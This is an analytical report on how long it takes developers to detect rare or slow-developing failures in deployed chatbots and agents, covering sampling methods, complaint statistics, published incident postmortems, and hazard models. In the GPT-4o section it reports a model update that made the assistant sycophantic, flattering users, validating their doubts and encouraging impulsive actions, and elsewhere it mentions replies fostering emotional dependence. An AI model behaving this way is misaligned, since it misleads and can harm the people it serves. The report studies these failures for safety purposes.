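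A developer can also vary the inputs rather than the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that errors clustered on a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning to pick such values more often and correcting for the oversampling, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer model runs for the same precision. However, their problems had a known list of blanks to fill, which conversations lack.

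Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could consist of nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each. The procedure starts with many random cases, keeps the 10% closest to failure, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats the selection until some cases fail. Multiplying the nine shares gives one in a billion, using thousands of cases rather than billions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the internal numbers from which a model picks its next word, because these can be changed in small steps, unlike words. Their method, GA-AMLS, measures closeness to "failure" by how near a preselected word is to becoming the model's first choice. They tested it on very small models with one, two and four layers, for which earlier researchers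 had run more than 4 billion random inputs to measure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. GA-AMLS was less biased than the best existing method, which tends to overestimate, but its errors varied more from word to word. The older method performed better when underestimates were treated as much worse than overestimates. Estimating the probability of a particular next word in a four-layer model is also very different from estimating that of a harmful reply by a commercial chatbot.

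An obvious next step is to combine these approaches. Parulekar and Liu suggest feeding their estimates into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues propose that future simulations oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. Both proposals would still need suitable inputs to start from.

### What the test inputs leave out

Like live traffic, replayed conversations can't reveal failures in a feature that users don't have yet, such as access to their mailboxes. The developer can invent test cases, but then the estimated rate depends on how well those cases match what users will do. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to such sudden changes in what a model can do. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model will also adjust their queries once they see how it responds.

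Gradual changes in use also affect the forecasts. In the GPT-5 data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Newer conversations should therefore make better test inputs.

The slow harms in this report are a different problem, because grading replies doesn't measure their effects on people over time. One of OpenAI's 20 categories, "emotional reliance", covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity. The simulation forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1. A better simulation might well correct that threefold error, since the replies can be graded. But counting the people who become dependent would require following them for months.

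Some of the replayed conversations may come from people who have used ChatGPT for years, so the method can test how a new model answers someone who is already dependent. But that person's habits developed with earlier models, and the simulation ends after the new model writes one reply, which the user never reads. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, and even a test of a whole conversation covers only one sitting.

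## Why can a frequent failure go unnoticed for weeks?

The waiting times so far end when a failure first occurs. After release, the developer usually learns of it only if a user recognises the failure and reports it. If users report a share s of the failures, the chance that an interaction produces a reported failure is p × s, and the wait for a 95% chance of at least one report is

days = 3 / (p × s × interactions per day).

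At a billion interactions a day, the three-day wait for a one-in-a-billion failure becomes a 30-day wait for the first report if users report one in ten of these failures. If nobody can recognise the failure, s is zero and no amount of traffic will produce a report.

### How many failures users report

Measuring s is hard because it requires knowing about the failures nobody reported. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that 372 Google developers gave an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. This rate doesn't measure s directly, since it includes praise and covers all turns, and people may well rate failures more often than ordinary replies. A language model used to classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages found a negative tone in about 7%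 of all turns. Tone is an imperfect guide too, because a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or happy with a wrong one.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found failures in 63% of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, counting any reply that missed what the user wanted. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, saw only lists of signals that several models had extracted from the conversations. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user clearly did, and the rest were mixed. Many of these conversations consist of one message and one reply, which gives the user no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the share without any sign fell to 50%. So if the judge was right, a developer who searched every longer conversation for signs of trouble would still miss about half of the failures in them.

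A low s, the share of failures that users report, cannot explain why a frequent failure goes unnoticed for weeks. Suppose one interaction in 10,000 fails and users report only 0.6% of the failures. At a billion interactions a day, users would file 600 reports a day, and the first would probably arrive within seven minutes.

### Reports among other complaints

Those 600 reports are mixed in with complaints about everything else. Suppose the service normally gets 10,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 500. The failure raises the daily total by 6%, or 1.2 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a rise at least that large about one day in nine. To avoid constant false alarms, a developer might wait for a rise of three standard deviations, which would take 1,500 extra complaints in a day.

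Averaging over several days helps, because chance rises and falls partly cancel out. If the days vary independently, the wait is

days = (3 × standard deviation / extra reports per day)².

The wait is about six days with 600 extra reports a day and 25 days with 300. Halving the number of extra reports therefore quadruples this wait but only doubles the wait for a first report.

More traffic may not shorten this wait. If complaints come in waves, such as after outages or product launches, doubling the number of users doubles both the waves and the extra reports caused by the failure. The operators of the larger service get their first report sooner but take just as long to notice that something has changed. If people complained independently of one another, the standard deviation of the complaint count would be only about 100, and 600 extra complaints would be obvious the same day.

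The content of the complaints can matter more than their number. If all 600 mentioned Korean words in an English reply, and the service normally got ten such complaints a day, the rise would be obvious within an hour. Complaints like "It seems worse this week" are much harder to separate from the usual ones.

Complaints can also increase without a new fault large enough to explain them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew a growing number of public complaints after the release of a new model in September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a dedicated team spent a week testing possible explanations and found several small problems but no single large one. The small problems included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. More people were also using Codex,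 and using it more often, which would increase complaints even if its quality stayed the same.

### Three incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published unusually detailed accounts of failures that their checks missed. The table draws on two from Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), and two from OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent.

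| What failed | What it touched | Began | Noticed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August 2025 | Complaints from early August, investigation in late August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Stray characters and errors in replies | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | During the same investigation | 2 September |
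| Faulty choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | During the same investigation | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code users who kept the default, as most did | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon afterwards | 7 April |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | Claude Code sessions after more than an hour idle | 26 March 2026 | After more than a week's search | 10 April |
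| Strict limits on reply length | Claude Code with three models | 16 April 2026 | In wider tests by 20 April | 20 April |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | ChatGPT, then with 500 million weekly users | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Rollback on 28 and 29 April |

### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, which it had set up for very long inputs. At that rate, 375 requests are enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure, so the first probably came almost immediately. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation and 30 days to begin deploying a fix. It hasn't published the number of requests, only the percentages affected.

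The failures were spread unevenly across users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing, and their reports conflicted.

On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sharply increased the number of misrouted requests. Complaints spiked the same day, but engineers did not immediately connect them to the change. By then the other two bugs were also active, each with different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic also says its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Its standard tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

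The stray characters were easier to recognise. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, which is clearly wrong whatever the question was. Anthropic reversed the change that caused the fault after eight days, compared with 30 days for the routing error. This comparison overstates the benefit of an easily recognised fault, because the engineers were already looking for faults when this one appeared.

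The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

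Yet the result of this calculation can be checked against an exact answer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one piece of code against a known result. Anthropic's announced remedies rely on more sensitive quality tests, run continuously on the live service. Hearn has a point, because a test can detect a mismatch between the shortcut and the exact calculation without anyone having to judge whether a reply is good. But the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a unit test would have had to include one of those to catch it.

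### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Long thinking had made the program seem frozen, and in internal tests the lower setting made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, then restored the higher default after 34 days. In this case the company knew what it had changed, and it spent much of the delay deciding whether the change was a mistake.

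The fault in idle sessions was a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to reduce delay and cost. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the problem hard to reproduce inside the company.

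A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within the hour can never trigger this fault, however many times the developer runs it. Anthropic called stale sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in sessions he had recently started. He had 11 open at the time. A programmer with his habits could hit the failure daily, while someone who closed each session after half an hour would never see it. Anthropic has not said what share of sessions had been idle for an hour.

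The length limits were instructions for the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested them for several weeks without seeing a decline in performance. In a broader set of tests during the April investigation, performance fell by 3% on one test.

A drop of a few percentage points is easy to mistake for chance. Suppose a model answers about half of 1,000 test questions correctly and scores three percentage points lower after a change. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard deviation of the difference would be 2.2 points, so the drop would be unremarkable. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the model the same questions before and after the change and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose 65 answers went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right.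 The other 900 questions don't help show whether the model declined, but a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the model had not become worse. With this method, the researchers could attribute measured drops as small as 0.3% to real decline. The method can still detect a decline only if the questions test whatever has become worse.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files before Anthropic published its explanation. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she described fit the three causes it identified. Session files are more useful than complaints here because they also record the sessions that nobody complained about.

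InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user who argued that a drop in Claude Code's quality is obvious in interactive use but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline until three tasks later. As people hand over more work without reading each step, s may fall even while exposure volume grows.

### What a soak period can reveal

After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic promised soak periods for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. A soak period is a fixed wait at limited scale before full release. Anthropic said it would combine this with broader tests and a gradual rollout, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

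The example with 10,000 daily complaints shows how long such a wait might need to be. If 1% of users get the change, they would normally send about 100 complaints a day, and the failure adds six. The developer can compare these users with everyone else on the same days, which cancels out the effects of outages and other shared causes. The remaining chance variation is about ten complaints a day, and the formula gives a wait of 25 days. If 10% of users get the change, they would normally send 1,000 complaints a day, with a chance variation of about 32. The failure adds 60, and the wait falls to two and a half days.

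More users make a soak period more sensitive, but it must still last long enough for a fault to appear. For example, the fault in idle sessions could not appear for any user in the first hour.

A small first release also works only if the developer measures the right thing. Anthropic was already trying changes on small groups in 2025, and OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update on some of its users before releasing it to everyone.

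### GPT-4o, April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, which means that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about this behaviour before release:

- The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.
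- In the A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger sample would not have fixed the A/B tests. Suppose that, in a test group, flattery causes 20 extra thumbs-down ratings from people who dislike it and prevents 30 from people who enjoy it. The new version gets ten fewer thumbs-down ratings, so it looks better. Testing it on ten times as many people would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

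OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, which made them a poor independent check on the model's behaviour. It suspects that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

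After the full release on 25 April, OpenAI monitored the update for two days, concluded that it was not behaving as intended, and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. OpenAI began rolling the update back the next day. Potts and Sudhof cite 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day for June 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT would receive about 10 billion messages in four days, though traffic was probably lower in April and other models answered some of the messages.

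Wide release revealed this problem quickly, as advocates of iterative deployment would expect. The tone was visible in individual replies, and everyone who used GPT-4o received the update within two days. But expert testers had noticed something before the release, so the release helped partly by providing enough evidence to overrule the favourable ratings. OpenAI had recognised a fault in the replies, but four days were too short to show slow effects on users.

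### What speeds up recognition

Some faults are harmless in any single reply and become noticeable only in large numbers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI found the increase while investigating complaints about an overfamiliar tone, but it did not seem alarming, and the first clue to the cause came only with GPT-5.4, months later. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Training for that personality had rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model showed the habit too.

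The goblin count also shows why it helps to divide the traffic by model, hardware or setting. Several overlapping faults look like one vague decline in the total, but each may stand out in the part of the traffic it affects. The Codex team therefore changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. Using reported conversations also eases the conflict with privacy, because users choose which ones to submit, but it doesn't help detect failures that users don't recognise.

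Automatic monitors work best when they have a definite standard, such as a limit on the rate of failed requests. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Part of the gap may be because the AI services were newer, with nearly half still in development or preview. But users often found the bad model output, which a monitor for crashes and delays can easily miss.

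Where no correct answer exists, a developer can check whether the model still behaves as it did before. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sent hourly requests to 189 model services and compared the probabilities the models gave to a single next word. In just over four months, it revealed 37 suspected changes without any user complaints. The method doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault. It could also easily miss a problem like Anthropic's routing error, because with 0.8% of requests misrouted, an hourly check would reach a wrong server about once every five days.

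User ratings are unlikely to reveal a fault that users like, so it has to be checked for in some other way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of one agent system in regular use, reports that 4,286 tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the system's silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user would was the most productive way to find failures, and the team made this a weekly half-hour session. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tests, because most of the failures collected in the paper are ones the tests had missed. The team also had a language model review the previous day's output each day. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but a flaw in how it sampled the output also led it to report that a complete text was cut off.

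## When can more users not replace longer exposure?

Adding up person-time makes people and years interchangeable. In an example from Martin's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time*, two deaths among 100 people followed for one year and two deaths among two people followed for 50 years both give a rate of two per 100 person-years. In *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, Rothman (2002) gives the general rule that one unit of time counts the same as another, whoever contributes it. If this held for harm to chatbot users, a company with 100 million users would collect about three person-years every second and could settle most questions about slow harm within hours.

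The two groups are equivalent only if the hazard is constant, so that someone in their 50th year of exposure is in no more danger than someone in their first. Kraemer (2009), in *Events per person-time (incidence rate)*, accepts that the rate is then the best way to compare a high-risk group with a low-risk one. But she thinks the hazard is seldom constant in medical research, and that when it isn't, the results are ambiguous at best and misleading at worst. She says this is true even when everyone enters the study at a fixed time, nobody drops out and everyone is followed for the same length of time. Kraemer recommends survival analysis, which uses when each case occurs as well as the total.

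*The Number Needed to Treat*, an article on medical statistics, illustrates how large the error can be with an imaginary one-year trial of 3,000 patients in three groups. A calculation from events per patient-year implies that doctors would have to treat five patients with one of the drugs for a year to prevent one case of liver failure, whereas survival curves give 77.

A short study can also rank two risks in the wrong order. In *Epidemiological Methods* (2009), Kraemer describes two hypothetical groups, one in which 50% of people eventually develop a disorder and one in which 30% do. Those in the second group who develop it tend to do so early, so that group looks worse off at first. She notes that such reversals are unusual. But if one occurred when a developer was comparing two versions of a chatbot, a month-long trial could favour the version that harms more people in the long run.

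Kraemer goes further and doubts that any real disorder has a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, everyone would eventually be affected, but with most disorders, many people never are. This objection matters little for rare failures. At a constant hazard of one in 10,000 per half-year, one person would wait about 5,000 years on average, and nobody will follow users long enough to see whether all of them are eventually affected. A hazard that changes within the first months is a more serious problem.

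Rothman's example of such a change is a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol while pregnant with them. Following a million of these daughters for their first year would have produced a million person-years of data and probably no cases.

Person-time is still useful. Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist who has defended it, gives the example of hospital infections. Researchers used to divide the number of infections by the number of admissions, which ignored how long each patient stayed and was at risk. Researchers can also avoid most of the problem with person-time by calculating a separate rate for each month of tenure, because the hazard then has to be roughly constant only within each month. But 30 days after a launch, no user has reached month six, so the rate for that month can't be calculated however many users the service has.

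### A hazard that changes with time

Engineers who test how long parts last often use the Weibull distribution, which the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced in 1951, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*. If n users all start together and only a small share of them are ever affected, the expected number of cases by time t is

expected cases = n × (t/η)^β.

The scale η (eta) stretches or compresses the curve in time, and the shape β (beta) determines whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises:

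h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β − 1).

When β is below 1, the hazard is highest at first and falls with exposure. A fault in account setup would behave this way, because people who get through their first days are mostly safe from it. When β is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to ordinary person-time. When β is above 1, the hazard grows with exposure, as it does for parts that wear out.

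To find the typical wait for a first case, set the expected number of cases to one and solve for t:

n × (t/η)^β = 1, so t = η × n^(−1/β).

| β | Hazard | Cases after twice the time | Wait for the first case with 1,000 times more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 1.4 times as many | A millionth as long |
| 1 | Constant | Twice as many | A thousandth |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to time | 4 times as many | About 1/32 |
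| 3 | Rises with the square of time | 8 times as many | A tenth |
| 10 | Rises very steeply | About 1,000 times as many | Half |

At β = 3, a user who has completed a tenth of the exposure has built up only a thousandth of the risk. A developer who wants the first case in a tenth of the time therefore needs a thousand times as many users.

Engineers deliberately trade the number of units tested against the length of the test. ReliaWiki's *Reliability Test Design*, an online engineering reference, gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of its units survive 100 hours. If β = 1.5, it can do this by running 86 units for 48 hours or 20 units for about 126 hours, provided none fails. The shorter test takes about 4,100 unit-hours and the longer one about 2,500. By the same formula, a one-hour test would need about 28,400 units. If the hazard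 were constant, any combination totaling about 2,840 unit-hours would be enough.

The engineer has to supply β before the test begins, usually from experience with similar products. A developer of a new kind of chatbot has much less of that experience.

### One user in 10,000 by day 180

The dependence in the first section's example affected one user in 10,000 after six months. Suppose now that a harm affects the same share by day 180 and that all users start on the same day, but that the path to that total can vary. The expected number of cases by day t is then n/10,000 × (t/180)^β. The wait for three expected cases, which gives a 95% chance of at least one, is

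t = 180 × (30,000/n)^(1/β) days.

To model a delay before failures can begin, engineers subtract a "failure free life" from t, according to Reliability Analytics, a set of online engineering tools. With a delay of 90 days and a constant hazard afterwards, the wait is 90 + 90 × 30,000/n days.

| Users | Constant hazard (β = 1) | Rising hazard (β = 3) | 90-day delay, then constant |
|---|---|---|---|
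| 30,000 | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| 1 million | 5.4 days | 56 days | 93 days |
| 100 million | 1.3 hours | 12 days | 90 days and 39 minutes |
| 1 billion | 8 minutes | 5.6 days | 90 days and 4 minutes |

Going from 1 million to 100 million users shortens the wait by a factor of 100 if the hazard is constant, but by a factor of less than five at β = 3. With the delay, the same increase shortens the wait by less than three days.

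The same total of user-days can therefore produce very different numbers of cases. At β = 3, 180 million user-days would produce 100 cases if a million users were followed for 180 days, about three if six million were followed for 30 days, and almost certainly none if 180 million were followed for one day (the expected number is 0.003).

The assumed hazard shape matters just as much when no cases have been observed. If a million users complete 30 days without a case, the rule of three limits the share affected by then to 3 in a million. At a constant hazard, the limit for day 180 is six times higher, or 18 in a million. At β = 3, it is 216 times higher, or about 650 in a million, which is more than six times the rate in the example. If the harm takes more than 30 days to appear, a month without a case sets no limit for day 180. Observing 100 million users for the same month without a case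 would make both day-180 limits 100 times lower, but would still set no limit on the delayed harm.

A larger user base still gives an earlier warning when the hazard rises without a delay. At β = 3, 100 million users reach three expected cases 44 days sooner than a million do. If the developer recognised and stopped the harm at once, about three people would have suffered it in either case. But if recognition and a fix took another 30 days, the larger release would lead to far more cases, about 130 compared with about 11 among the million users. If the hazard instead had the 90-day delay, the figures would be about 3,300 and 36.

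### The first cases among 100 million users

At β = 3, the model gives a 90% chance that the first case among 100 million users occurs between day 3 and day 12. This narrow range depends on the extreme early tail of the curve, which a study of ordinary size can't measure because the harm has reached only 3 users in 100 million by day 12.

A second curve also has β = 3 and reaches one in 10,000 by day 180, but it begins after a 30-day delay. With 100 million users, the expected number of cases reaches three on day 40 instead of day 12. In a study of 30,000 users, the first curve predicts 0.38 cases by day 90 and the second 0.19, and both predict three by day 180. Three cases are too few to tell the curves apart, even though they differ by four weeks on when a large service would get its first warning.

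The smooth curve without a delay can also predict too few early cases. Perhaps one user in a million is so vulnerable that the harm sets in within the first week. A study of 30,000 users would have about a 3% chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include about 100. The curve predicts only 0.6 cases in that week. The developer would be warned early, but could not tell from those 100 cases whether few others would ever follow or another 10,000 would appear by day 180.

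At β = 0.5, the formula predicts three cases among 100 million users within 1.4 seconds of launch, before anyone could have read a reply. The constant-hazard figure of 1.3 hours is hardly more believable for dependence, which by definition takes time to develop. Weibull himself called it hopeless to expect a theoretical basis for functions like this one, in a passage quoted in tetraquark's blog post *Visualizing Weibull*. A curve that fits well where a study has plenty of cases may therefore be badly wrong at one in ten million.

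### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Some machine failures have depended on how long the machine had been running, and engineers could later work out exactly why. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the failure to a clock error that grew as long as the system stayed on.

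The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer converted that number into a form with only 24 bits of precision, which made the time wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. Once the radar had spotted a possible Scud, it looked for it again only inside a calculated area called the range gate. The clock error shifted this area by 7 metres after one hour, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. The missile lay outside the range gate after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

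Turning the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A hundred batteries restarted every eight hours could have run for years without missing a Scud because of this fault, while one battery left on for a full day would have been unable to track one. The Army had designed the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, so the use its designers expected would never have kept the system running long enough for the fault to become dangerous.

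In this case there was also a way to predict the failure without waiting for it. Israeli commanders had fitted data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders avoided for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so the limit follows from one line of arithmetic:

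8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours.

Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not do this calculation. They assumed nobody ran a battery that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

An early sign of harm to people, such as lost sleep, might serve the same purpose as the shifting range gate. The Patriot calculation worked because the error grew at a constant rate and engineers knew the point at which tracking would fail. Researchers probably won't know how a user's sleep loss will progress or at what point it would lead to serious harm, so it could justify concern well before they could use it to make a forecast.

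### The Zune players

Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune portable music players began to freeze at 12:01 a.m. on 31 December 2008. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008) attributed the failure to the internal clock software, which could not handle the last day of a leap year. Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009) reported an estimated 1 million disabled players. The problem resolved itself when the date changed to 1 January, as Microsoft had told owners it would.

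According to the company's Q&A, which Bott (2008) reposted in *The fix for the Zune leap year bug*, all players of this model were potentially affected. Other models were unaffected because they lacked the part concerned. The model dated from 2006, according to the statement in ABC News' *Microsoft Says Leap Year Bug Caused Zune Failures*, so 2008 was the first leap year in which anyone had used it. If a million players had been in use since 1 January 2008, they would have accumulated 365 million player-days by the evening of 30 December without this failure occurring once. Having ten times as many players, or using each one ten times as much, would not have revealed the bug by then.

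The usual analysis counts time from the day each person started, which makes exposure and date easy to confuse. Martin, in *Assumptions*, points out that this removes calendar time from the results. The Zune failures would all fall on the same day if plotted by date, but this analysis would show a Zune bought on Christmas Day failing after six days and one bought two years earlier failing after about 740. Because the failures would be spread over every length of ownership, an analyst might think the hazard had little to do with time.

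Having many users did help once 31 December 2008 came, because customers alerted Microsoft early that morning and its engineers identified the cause the same day. Before then, an engineer could have found the fault with a single player by setting its clock forward to that date, if someone had thought to try it.

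## Do failures in long conversations and long agent runs need months to appear?

These failures usually don't need months to appear. They depend on duration, but that duration is counted in conversation turns or agent steps, which machines get through quickly. Suppose a failure becomes possible only at turn 200. If a second model plays the user and each message takes ten seconds to write, a test conversation reaches that turn in about 67 minutes. With enough computers, a developer can run 3,000 such conversations at once. If the failure occurs in one in 1,000 of them, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it within those 67 minutes.

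Extra computers can't shorten a single conversation, because each reply has to wait for the message before it. The minimum wait is therefore the length of one conversation or run. An agent that works for two weeks takes at least two weeks to test, unless the developer simulates the slow parts, such as waiting for a colleague to answer an e-mail. The developer can also save a run at a late step and start many copies from there. But the copies share everything up to that step, so testing 1,000 copies reveals less than testing 1,000 separate runs.

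### Ten failures a day

Enough real users can also produce long conversations quickly. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 reaches 200 turns. If one in 1,000 of those 10,000 long conversations fails, the service has ten failures a day on average and a 95% chance of at least one within about seven hours.

Finding one of them is harder. A reviewer who reads 100,000 conversations chosen at random can expect only ten long ones, with a 1% chance that at least one of them contains the failure. A 95% chance would require reading 30 million random conversations, or 3,000 if the reviewer reads only long ones.

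An automatic classifier has the same difficulty. One that wrongly flags 1% of conversations would raise a million false alarms a day across the whole service, but only 100 a day among the long conversations, few enough for a small team to check.

Someone who has the right conversation may still miss the failure if they see only isolated replies. Information about a medicine in reply 200 might look ordinary but be dangerous given what the user wrote at turn 30. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern of a long conversation is more concerning.

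As with person-time, many short conversations can replace a long one in testing only if the hazard is constant throughout a conversation. If the hazard rises with length, short tests make the system look safer than it is.

### Does an agent's hazard change during a task?

The largest body of evidence on agents comes from METR, a research organisation that tests them on tasks, mostly in software. It measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it, and summarises each agent by its 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

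Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

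The half-life also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

A constant hazard predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, it was about four times shorter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter. Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than the half-life implies, as they would if the hazard were highest at the start.

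In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted the Weibull model to METR's data and found a shape parameter β below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. At that value, the hazard per minute falls by 60% when the task length grows tenfold. For people, β was about 0.37, which means the hazard falls even more steeply.

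These curves are of limited help for rare failures. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. If the data leave that much doubt about the task length at which 1% of runs fail, they can't establish the length at which one in a million fails.

A more basic problem, which Ord raised in a 2025 footnote, is that a falling hazard can result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a 10% risk of failure each minute and the other half have a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% in the first minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average is about 1.5%, although no task has become safer.

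Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curves can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely researchers measure the curves. Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task instead. If the hazard is constant, two separate one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first hour of a new one, so the two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is.

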